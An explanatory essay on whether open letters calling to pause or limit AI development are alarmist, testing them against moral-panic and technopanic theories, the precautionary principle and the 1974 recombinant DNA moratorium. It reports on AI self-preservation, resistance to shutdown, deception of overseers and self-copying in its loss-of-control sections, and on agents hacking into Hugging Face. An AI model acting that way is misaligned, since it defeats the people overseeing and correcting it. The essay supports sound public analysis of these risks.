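# Calls to pause or restrict AI development: alarmism or a proportionate response to risk?

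## What the open letters on AI have asked for

Since January 2015, researchers, campaigners and employees of AI companies have published open letters about the dangers of advanced AI. The first asked for more research into making AI safe. Later ones asked companies or governments to stop, slow or forbid some AI development. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics have called nearly all of these letters alarmist, while supporters regard them as a proportionate response to a serious risk.

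Seven texts account for most of this history. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published five of them, so the number of letters is a poor measure of how many separate groups are worried.

### Frontier models and the fear of losing control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and code or producing images. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given date, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but has long since ceased to be one. Laws need a more precise criterion than "most capable", and according to the think tank Third Way, they most often use the amount of computation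 that goes into training a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds a feature that matters more for the argument about limits, which is that developers cannot readily predict what a frontier model will be able to do before they build it, and may not know immediately afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic effects such as job losses. People disagree most about loss of control, which is one kind of malfunction. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

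The usual argument for why a machine would resist human control is called instrumental convergence, and it does not assume malice or consciousness. A system pursuing almost any long-term goal will get further with more money, computing power or access, and will fail if somebody switches it off or changes the goal. A sufficiently goal-directed system would therefore tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, even if nobody had designed it to. For this to become dangerous, the system would also need certain abilities and tendencies, including deceiving its overseers and copying itself to other computers.

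The same outcome could also come about more slowly, without any AI resisting people. Companies and governments would hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors do, until the decisions become too complex for people to check.

Most failures of control would be minor or reversible. Researchers who fear human extinction are concerned with the most extreme failures, in which the harm is enormous and nobody can stop it. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system existed when the letters of 2015 and 2023 appeared. The argument about it rested on reasoning about how goal-directed systems would behave, and much of it still does.

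### What an open letter is for

An open letter is mostly meant for readers other than its nominal addressee, and one of its purposes is to show agreement. The organisers of two of the seven texts, in 2023 and 2025, said they aimed to create "common knowledge", and John Schulman, the chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason for signing the employees' statement of 2026. A belief is common knowledge when many people hold it and each knows that the others do. Knowing this can matter a good deal to a researcher who keeps quiet for fear of sounding foolish, or to a company that would slow down if it thought its rivals would too. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute guessed that the leading AI companies would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one.

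The letters also aim to attract press coverage. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed 13 outlets that had reported on the first letter. In 2023 the institute claimed "intense media coverage" for its call for a pause and hoped that the letter would "help channel the political will" for new rules. It also pointed out that the UN agency UNESCO had already used the letter to press member states on AI ethics.

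Signatures on an open letter are some evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, but they don't show that the text is right or that the signatories agree on the reasons. Staff of the institute wrote the 2023 letter after consulting a few AI researchers and heads of non-profits, and everybody else first saw it when asked to sign. The institute conceded that not all signatories agreed with every word, and that pranksters had added some false names before publication. A short letter is easier to gather signatures for because there is less in it to object to, but readers learn less from it about what the signatories would support.

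### Four kinds of text

Signatories of a **bare statement of danger** name a risk and urge people to take it seriously, but propose no measure. The clearest case is the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not specify how likely extinction is, who should act or what they should do, so a person could sign it and favour anything from a few research grants to a worldwide ban. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed, but signing did not commit them to slower development.

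A **request for research** calls for more study of the risks without asking anyone to build less. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended "expanded research" on making capable systems do what people want, and attached a document with examples. The signatories expected AI to do a great deal of good, possibly even ending disease and poverty. The Cambridge research centre CSER, whose founders had all signed, fairly summarised the whole letter in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) as a call "for more research on robust and beneficial AI". Within days of the letter, Elon Musk, another signatory, gave 10 million US dollars in grants for this research, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

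*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asks for **the means to limit** AI development. Its 1,171 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time", and that no company or country will slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some went further in personal comments that the others did not sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

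A **request for limits** is a call to stop, slow, cap or forbid some AI development. The three examples among the seven texts differ considerably in scope. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", in a letter that Stop Killer Robots (2015) reproduces in full. The ban would cover weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. Musk, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis signed both this letter and the research letter of six months earlier, so looking at who signed a letter is not a reliable way to tell which kind it is.

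The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It did not ask for a pause on other AI research or on products already on the market. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), has no time limit. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

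Some texts combine several kinds of request. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference in California, contain 23 short rules. One calls for research funding, another for cooperation between developers so that they don't cut corners on safety, and a third for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves. The pause letter also called for research funding and for tracking large pools of computing power. The table sorts each text by its strongest request.

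| Date | Text | Published by | What the signatories asked for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research letter | Future of Life Institute | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Request for research |
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter | AI and robotics researchers, with the Future of Life Institute (copy: Stop Killer Robots) | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Request for limits |
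| 2017 | Asilomar principles | Future of Life Institute | Research funding, cooperation on safety, strict controls on self-improving AI | Mixed: research, with conditions on some development |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Request for limits (pause, with a moratorium as fallback) |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | That the world treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority; no measure | Bare statement of danger |
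| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | No development of superintelligence before scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | Request for limits (prohibition) |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | Request for the means to limit |

People easily confuse the different kinds of letter. Michigan Public (2023), reporting on the extinction statement, said experts had declared it "time to impose limits" on AI, but the signed sentence does not say that. The mistake is understandable, because in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place". But he was speaking for himself, and the several hundred other signatories had agreed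 only to the sentence.

Signatories can also disagree about what they have signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell's view that the superintelligence statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text better supports the second reading. It contains the word "prohibition", and one of its two conditions, public support, is not a safety measure. Under that condition, a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would still be forbidden if the public did not want it.

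### Why the kind of request matters

If the evidence shows only that loss of control is possible, and nobody can say how likely it is, that is still enough to justify funding research. The cost is modest, everyone remains free to keep building, and the results are useful even if the fear turns out to be groundless, since research is how people would find that out. A ban is much harder to justify on the same evidence. It would give up benefits, in medicine for instance, so its defenders would need to show that the danger is grave and likely enough to outweigh that loss, that a ban would reduce the danger, and that no milder measure would do nearly as well.

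Uuk and colleagues examined 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered the whole of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. They found six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception and self-preservation. That term describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. The evidence leaned against situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), and two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. They advised continued investment in better evaluation and warned against both dismissal and "short-term alarm". Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a prohibition the year before, so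 a wish to play down the risk is unlikely to explain the modest rating.

This probably doesn't settle the matter against limits. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025 and stresses that it does not refute the theoretical argument. It also notes that convincing evidence of the most dangerous properties may be unobtainable, because no responsible researcher would let a system escape to prove that it can. Anyone who insists on such proof before accepting any limit may not get it until the disaster happens. Bengio and colleagues describe the general predicament as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. Requesting the means to limit development is one way to respond to this dilemma. Supporters of such a request need to show only that a slowdown might be wanted at short notice and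 that the tools take time to build, which is more than a request for research requires but much less than a ban does.

### Tone, claim and demand

Critics who call a text "alarmist" may be objecting to its tone, its factual claim or its demand, and they do not always make clear which. A text can be alarming in one of these respects and not in the others. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) called the extinction statement "ominous" and added "Yikes", though the statement's wording is dry. People were frightened by its claim that extinction is a real enough prospect to belong beside nuclear war, and it made hardly any demand. The autonomous weapons letter is far more vivid, with references to assassinations, ethnic cleansing and "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It also made large claims: that such weapons were feasible within years, that a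 global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead, and that the weapons would become cheap and in time reach the black market and terrorists. Its demand was narrower, a ban on one class of weapon that would leave the rest of AI alone. The superintelligence statement has the flattest prose of the three and much the largest demand.

The pause letter drew objections both to its claims about AI and to its demand for a pause. It asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which is strong language for a letter requesting a six-month pause. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute responded to the complaint that the letter fed "AI hype" by saying that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would come, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. To the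 worry that other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was too short for that. A critic could believe human-level AI was close and still consider a pause useless, or find the talk of replacement overblown and still welcome six months to write safety rules for existing models.

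## Tests for calling a warning alarmist

Critics who call a warning about AI alarmist often draw on theories of how societies come to fear the wrong things. Each theory has conditions that a critic must show are met before the label is fair. The oldest of these theories comes from the sociology of youth crime.

### Moral panic

In 1960s Britain, scuffles between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, caused an outcry that the sociologist Stanley Cohen thought was far out of proportion to the damage. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), he called such an outcry a "moral panic" and described its typical course. People come to see a condition, event or group as a threat to their society's values. The mass media stereotype it, while editors, bishops and politicians denounce it and recognised experts offer diagnoses and cures. The alarm then usually passes, though it sometimes leads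 to new laws. Cohen called the people who are blamed "folk devils".

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda give five marks of a moral panic in *Moral Panics* (1994). A critic has to show that people are worried about some conduct (concern), are angry with those they hold responsible (hostility), and broadly agree that the threat is serious (consensus). The critic also has to show that the worry exceeds what a realistic appraisal would support (disproportion), and that it flared up suddenly and may die down as fast (volatility). Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds two marks from Cohen's original account: the reaction has a moral side, and people treat the conduct as a symptom of something wrong with society at large.

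The open letters on AI fit this list poorly. Their signatories are concerned, but the obvious folk devils would be the AI companies, and the heads of three of them signed the extinction statement. There is no consensus, since critics have attacked nearly every letter. The worry has also persisted, with letters appearing over eleven years. Garland also distinguishes moral panics from fear of material hazards such as nuclear accidents, which threaten people's health and lives rather than their moral code. He warns against drawing that line too sharply, because arguments about hazards often turn into arguments about how people should live. Still, losing control of a machine is mainly a material hazard. Anyone who calls the letters a moral panic is therefore relying almost entirely on the claim that the worry is disproportionate.

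### Technopanics and threat inflation

Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) applied the idea to technology. He uses "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially to young people's use of it. The argument behind it has three steps: B is frightening, doing A will cause B, so you shouldn't do A. For example, campaigners against violent video games argue that playing them will make children commit violence later, so nobody should let children play them.

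Thierer challenges such arguments with a few questions. Is there solid evidence that the games cause violence? Could something else, such as a child's upbringing or mental state, explain it? Do all children react in the same way? Would a milder measure be enough, such as teaching children about what they see? He thinks technopanics depend above all on "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy studies for attempts by elites to make a threat seem larger or more urgent than "a disinterested analysis would justify". To prove threat inflation, a critic must therefore show that the warning goes beyond what such an analysis supports.

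Thierer also treats fear appeals as logical fallacies or as arguments resting on myths, which seems too strong. "Don't mix bleach with ammonia, because the fumes are poisonous" has the same three steps and is good advice. Fear appeals should be judged by whether their premises are true, and Thierer's own questions are a sensible way to find out.

Thierer's preferred remedy is harder to apply to AI. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, it matched advertisements to the text of users' emails, and some privacy advocates campaigned to ban the practice. By mid-2012, roughly 425 million people were using the service. Thierer infers that people adapt, and that learning and coping usually serve them better than banning things in advance. But anyone who disliked Gmail could use another service, and if the critics had been right, everyone would have survived to learn from the mistake. Neither would be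 true of an AI system that escaped human control on a large scale. Thierer has nevertheless extended the argument to AI. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics about AI.

### Cycles of fear

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben looked at past worries about novels, radio and smartphones to explain why such panics repeat. According to the magazine Future, the cycle she described starts when a new technology changes the behaviour of people considered vulnerable, such as children, and the public connects the change with a larger worry it already had. Politicians take up the issue because a technology is easier to blame than inequality. They turn to researchers, who start almost from scratch with each technology and work so slowly that the public is worrying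 about a newer one before the answers arrive.

If Orben is right, old fears fade because people's attention moves on. Evidence did not calm the worry in any of the cases that *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* covers. So even though nobody worries about radio now, that does not mean research showed the worry was baseless. Orben mostly criticizes research, including work in her own field. In a passage reprinted in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, she warns that psychology could become "an accomplice" to the cycle.

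ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast, introduced Orben's research with talk of "generations of fear mongers". ITIF, a Washington think tank, had earlier given a mock "Luddite Award" to people who warned about AI. Orben herself has not dismissed warnings about AI in this way. In a later statement published by the University of Cambridge, she urged scientists and policymakers to build a better system before AI "further exposes society to the risks of unchecked technological change".

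The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, described a more elaborate cycle in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, by Grady and Castro, divides the cycle into four stages and illustrates them with printed books, recorded sound and film.

In the "Trusting Beginnings" stage, few people know the technology and fear is low. The 15th-century abbot Johannes Trithemius defended copying by hand against the printing press, but printed books were rare and few people shared his concern. The stage ends when campaigners have no real misuse to point to and spread claims about imaginary misuse. As a recent example, Grady and Castro cite the campaign group AccessNow, which falsely claimed that Microsoft had trained a speech generator by secretly listening to users of its Teams software. The recordings came from a public audio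 collection.

In the next stage, "Rising Panic", industries that feel threatened lead the opposition, journalists compete for the most lurid story and politicians repeat the fears. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed cheap novels for murders and suicides. In the 1920s they blamed jazz, which records had made widely available, for delinquency and murder, and a physician in Heidelberg linked the "jazz age" to tooth decay. Fear of film led to restrictions. A production code in the United States required film-makers to promote good behaviour, and some British local authorities banned *Scarface* in 1932.

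Fears fade in the third stage, once the public has used the technology and likes it. In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians banned its members from making recordings. A poll found that 73 per cent of Americans wanted legal action against the union, which later lifted the ban in return for royalties. In the last stage, "Moving On", people laugh at the old fears, and sometimes those who voiced them do too. As British home secretary in 1916, Herbert Samuel blamed films for much of the recent rise in juvenile delinquency. In 1932, when he was home secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema prevented more crime than it caused.

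Grady and Castro placed generative AI at the "Rising Panic" stage. They cited Italy's ban on ChatGPT, last-minute amendments to the EU's AI Act, and the pause letter, and they called the letter's more than 25,000 signatories "alarmists". They advised governments to hold off on laws aimed directly at generative AI until the final stage. Their argument works only if fears about generative AI share the features that made earlier fears wrong.

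### The missing warnings

Grady and Castro took their examples from technologies whose critics now look silly, so they had hardly any chance of finding a warning that proved right. To learn something about a new warning from the uproar around it, one would have to know how often true warnings cause an uproar too. Bayes' rule makes the point exactly:

odds that a warning is unfounded, given an uproar = odds before the uproar × P(uproar if unfounded) ÷ P(uproar if true)

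If true warnings produce lurid headlines and worried politicians about as often as unfounded ones do, the uproar is not evidence of whether a warning is true. Grady and Castro's history is evidence only about unfounded warnings. Other researchers have counted false alarms, meaning warnings that led to restrictions and later proved unfounded, across many kinds of hazard, but Grady and Castro did not try to. They also did not include cases like tobacco, whose makers assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, as Yampolskiy (2021) recalls in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

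Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes people less afraid, as the cycle requires. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, people who have experience with a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* lists portable cameras, drones and wearable devices among the technologies that raised privacy fears before people accepted them. But people also get used to real dangers, as many smokers did with cigarettes.

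Fear can also subside because somebody dealt with the problem. Grady and Castro partly concede this, writing that a fear that never came true may have pointed to a real risk, to which society then adapted. They also think age ratings for films have merit. So the critics of film were partly right and one of the remedies was sensible, yet Grady and Castro still include the episode in their history as a panic.

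Grady and Castro's advice to governments has a more serious flaw. The final stage arrives only when the fears have turned out to be groundless, so if the fears are justified, a government following the advice would keep waiting. They allow for laws against "actual harms", which is reasonable for harms such as deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people), where victims can come forward and legislators can respond. But this doesn't help with a harm that would be irreversible the first time it happened.

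### Disproportionate to what?

For ordinary dangers, a critic can compare the reaction with recorded harm. Garland describes the alarm in Britain in early 2007 after a run of fatal shootings in London, when one politician declared that the country needed to be "recivilized" although police figures showed murders and gun crime falling. Even with these figures, the comparison is not simple, because murders had been increasing over the previous two decades.

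No superintelligent system has ever existed, so the absence of disasters caused by losing control of one is very weak evidence about how likely they would be. Some sociologists doubt that proportion can be measured even in easier cases. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, concludes that nobody can judge due proportion scientifically. Garland is more optimistic and thinks evidence can settle how common some conduct is, how much damage it does and even how large a risk is, though not how much people ought to mind. He is probably right about risks with a track record, but for an unprecedented risk, both critics and campaigners rely on arguments, analogies and laboratory results.

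Critics can still check a warning claim by claim. When Goode defended the concept of moral panic years later, using the LSD scare as an example, he pointed to sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. An invented anecdote is false whatever the true size of the danger. Similarly, a letter in 2026 would have gone beyond the conflicting evidence that Uuk and colleagues reviewed if it had stated as established fact that AI systems can already copy themselves and survive outside the laboratory, but not if it had only called loss of control possible.

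Critics should also be prepared to find that the warning was right. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, set out to show that worries about child pornography on the internet were overblown. He found a great deal of it, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and instead wrote a book to raise public concern.

Cohen also studied the opposite error, which he called denial, in which people fail to react to something that deserves a reaction. Yampolskiy applies the term to AI, defining AI risk denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". His evidence for a consensus consists largely of open letters and the existence of safety research centres. This takes for granted much of what the sceptics dispute, and careless talk of panic has the same weakness. He is more careful about superintelligence, where he accepts that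 the evidence is weaker and that "skepticism" is a fairer word.

### An "inverted" panic

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (November 2026) tried to apply Cohen's account to AI in detail. They define a moral panic as public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, and they think the panic about AI departs from the classic pattern in two ways, which they call an inversion. First, they argue that the main voices are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, whereas normally outsiders condemn a marginal group. Second, they argue that the folk devil is an imaginary, hugely capable version of a commercial product.

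Luccioni and LaCroix argue that a company would frighten people about its own product because something able to destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. Fear can also justify licensing rules that small competitors cannot afford, and it draws attention away from the industry's use of electricity, water, labour and other people's work. They think the vagueness of the word "AI" makes all this easier, because speakers can switch from talking about an existing chatbot to talking about a superintelligence that may never exist. They would rather governments applied ordinary law, such as negligence and consumer protection law, to particular products.

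The inversion is less novel than Luccioni and LaCroix suggest. Garland mentions record producers who tried to provoke a panic about the drug ecstasy at Acid House raves because it brought them free publicity. The inversion also applies to only some of the warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves note that some of the field's most revered researchers have warned of existential risk, and the Future of Life Institute, which published most of the letters, does not sell AI.

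Arguments from motive can also support the opposite conclusion. Five years earlier, Yampolskiy had argued that AI developers had every reason to play down the danger to avoid regulation, as tobacco and oil companies had done. If a company's warnings are marketing and its reassurances are self-protection, outsiders can't learn much about the danger from either and will have to look at other evidence.

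Luccioni and LaCroix's definition requires them to show disproportion, but they offer little evidence of it. They cite empirical work on one fear, that AI companions will leave people isolated, and report that early anxieties were often exaggerated. For catastrophic risk, they list alarming headlines and describe the scenarios as speculative. The headlines show that the coverage is dramatic, but Luccioni and LaCroix give no estimate of the danger to compare it with, so they assume the coverage is excessive without showing it.

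Luccioni and LaCroix's discussion of a recent incident has the same gap. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presented a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of software. They may well be right that OpenAI should answer for it under ordinary law. But a company can be negligent and its product also dangerous, and deciding who is liable doesn't help anyone estimate how bad the next incident could be.

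They also judge similar demands differently depending on the reason for them. They say that protesters who want a moratorium on data centres because of water and power are reacting directly to real hardship, but that fear of losing control of AI is part of the panic. Garland remarks that sociologists rarely use the label "moral panic" for concerns they share.

Their point about vague language is more useful. A warning about "AI" in general is almost impossible to check. The pause letter was fairly specific, since it named systems more powerful than GPT-4. The superintelligence statement is about something nobody has built, so its claims are much harder to test.

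### Who deserves a hearing

In *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy examined disasters that happened after people ignored an expert's warning, including the flooding of New Orleans in 2005, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. The ignored experts had proven technical expertise, reasoned from data, questioned received opinion and felt personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many were also anxious and rather off-putting. Clarke and Eddy found that officials tend to dismiss warnings of an event that has never happened before or sounds outlandish, especially when it's nobody's job to deal with it.

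These marks help an official decide whom to listen to, but they can't establish who is right, because many people with bad theories are also anxious, off-putting and sure of their data. Clarke and Eddy drew the marks largely from warnings that had come true, so their method has the same selection problem as the tech panic cycle, in the opposite direction.

Clarke and Eddy present Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, as a possible Cassandra. Grady and Castro instead use him as an example of alarmism as "a lucrative business". They cite nearly 15 million US dollars in grants to his non-profit from 2016 to 2020 and his prediction that superhuman AI would arrive by 2021. The grants have no bearing on whether he is right. The failed prediction counts against his judgement of timing, but not against his reasons for thinking such a system dangerous.

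Climate science offers a better test of whether experts who warn tend to exaggerate, because some of its predictions can now be checked. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reported in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013) that scientists had underestimated important changes more often than they had overestimated them, particularly in the assessments of the UN's climate panel. They suggested that the scientific ideals of restraint and moderation push researchers towards less dramatic figures. The same may not hold for the AI letters, because climate assessments are written by large committees that have to agree on a text, whereas an open letter attracts people who are worried enough to sign. The finding is still evidence against assuming that a scientist who gives a warning must be exaggerating.

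### When a measure is proportionate

An accurate warning can still come with a bad proposal, so the proposal should be tested separately. Much of the debate over how to judge such proposals concerns the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments may act against a possible harm before the science is certain. Burnett finds the principle vague and thinks it leads to arbitrary regulation. Thierer attacks a strict version, under which nobody may use an innovation until its developers have proved it harmless.

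The European Commission's *Communication on the Precautionary Principle* (2000) asks regulators first to identify a potential harm and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can, including how uncertain it is. Any measure must then be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, free of discrimination, and consistent with their measures in comparable cases. Regulators must examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, and review the measure as new evidence comes in. They should also decide who has to produce the missing evidence. The Commission recognises that a total ban will sometimes be disproportionate and sometimes be the only possible response.

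The superintelligence statement demands scientific consensus before development goes ahead, which puts it closer to the strict version of the precautionary principle that Thierer attacks. That alone does not make it disproportionate by the Commission's standard.

The five questions below are for judging calls to pause or restrict AI development. The first is about what a text claims, and the other four are about what it demands. None is about tone or motive.

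1. *Does the claim fit the evidence of its date?* It would be unfair to judge a letter of 2015 by what people learned in 2026. A claim that something could happen needs a sound argument and perhaps some early experiments, while a claim that it is likely or close needs a good deal more. A warning can be reasonable when made and still turn out wrong, or turn out right by luck.

2. *Would the measure work?* Its supporters need to show that it would reduce the danger even if some companies or countries refused to take part. For a pause, they also need an answer to the problem of capability overhang, in which progress in chips, data or methods builds up during the pause and is released at once when it ends.

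3. *Would a milder measure do?* Thierer and the Commission agree on this question, though on little else. If safety tests before release would remove nearly as much of the danger as a ban, then the ban is too harsh.

4. *Do the expected benefits exceed the costs?* If a measure lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would do harm H, and the measure costs C, it is worth taking when Δp × H is greater than C. Nobody knows Δp for an unprecedented risk, but one can work out how large it would have to be, which is C ÷ H, and ask whether that is believable. C has to include the benefits of AI that people would lose or get later.

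5. *Can it be reversed?* A six-month pause is easier to undo than a treaty, and either is easier to undo than human extinction. But measures that are reversible on paper do not always end when they should. Garland points out that moral panics have left behind systems of regulation and control that lasted long after the fear had gone, so a proposal should state who can lift the restriction and on what evidence.

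## Moratoria and warnings in other fields before 2015

Biology offers some evidence on whether temporary restrictions end when they should. Biologists, or the governments that fund them, suspended certain experiments in 1974, 2012 and 2014 because of dangers that nobody had yet observed, and each time the work eventually resumed. The 1974 pause has become a model for some people who worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute produced its AI principles at a 2017 conference at Asilomar, the California site where the biologists had met to decide how to end that pause.

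### The recombinant DNA letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. They called the result recombinant DNA. The bacterium was usually *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory into the population.

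Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into this, and Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, led the academy's committee. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some researchers were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had voluntarily given up two years earlier. "I was really shocked," he recalled.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

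- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, which those strains did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The fear was that bacteria in people's bodies would pick up such molecules and that more people would get cancer.

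The letter's eleven signatories asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans for a third kind of work, putting animal DNA into bacteria. They also requested a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were going by "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that their requests might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

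Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science. It also describes the letter as requesting a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general. This common simplification makes the precedent look much broader than it was.

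### Asilomar and the end of the pause

About 150 scientists from around the world and some lawyers met at Asilomar in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and defined four levels of containment.

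| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that are unlikely to be much more harmful than the original | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
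| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

DNA from mammals or birds called for moderate containment because it might carry viruses that can infect people. DNA from cold-blooded animals usually needed only low containment. Most experiments with animal viruses, deferred since the letter, could now go ahead under moderate containment. A few experiments remained off limits, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

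An idea that gained support at the meeting made this possible. Biologists could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which Berg and colleagues expected to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude". They also wrote that the rules should be strictest at the start, and that many of the hazards might turn out to be smaller than they suspected.

According to *Asilomar Conference*, the NIH modeled its 1976 guidelines on those from Asilomar and could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored them. Some politicians wanted stricter limits, and that summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, which lasted until early 1977.

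Meanwhile the evidence was becoming more reassuring. In one test, government scientists did what the letter had warned against: they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Hardly any of the mice became infected, and the modified bacteria proved far less dangerous than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules substantially in 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments.

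Biologists still disagree about whether all this was necessary. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon decided the danger was imaginary and that he and his colleagues had burdened their own field with pointless rules. Berg continued to defend the episode, partly because he thought it had earned the public's trust, though he acknowledged that millions of experiments had since caused no documented harm to public health.

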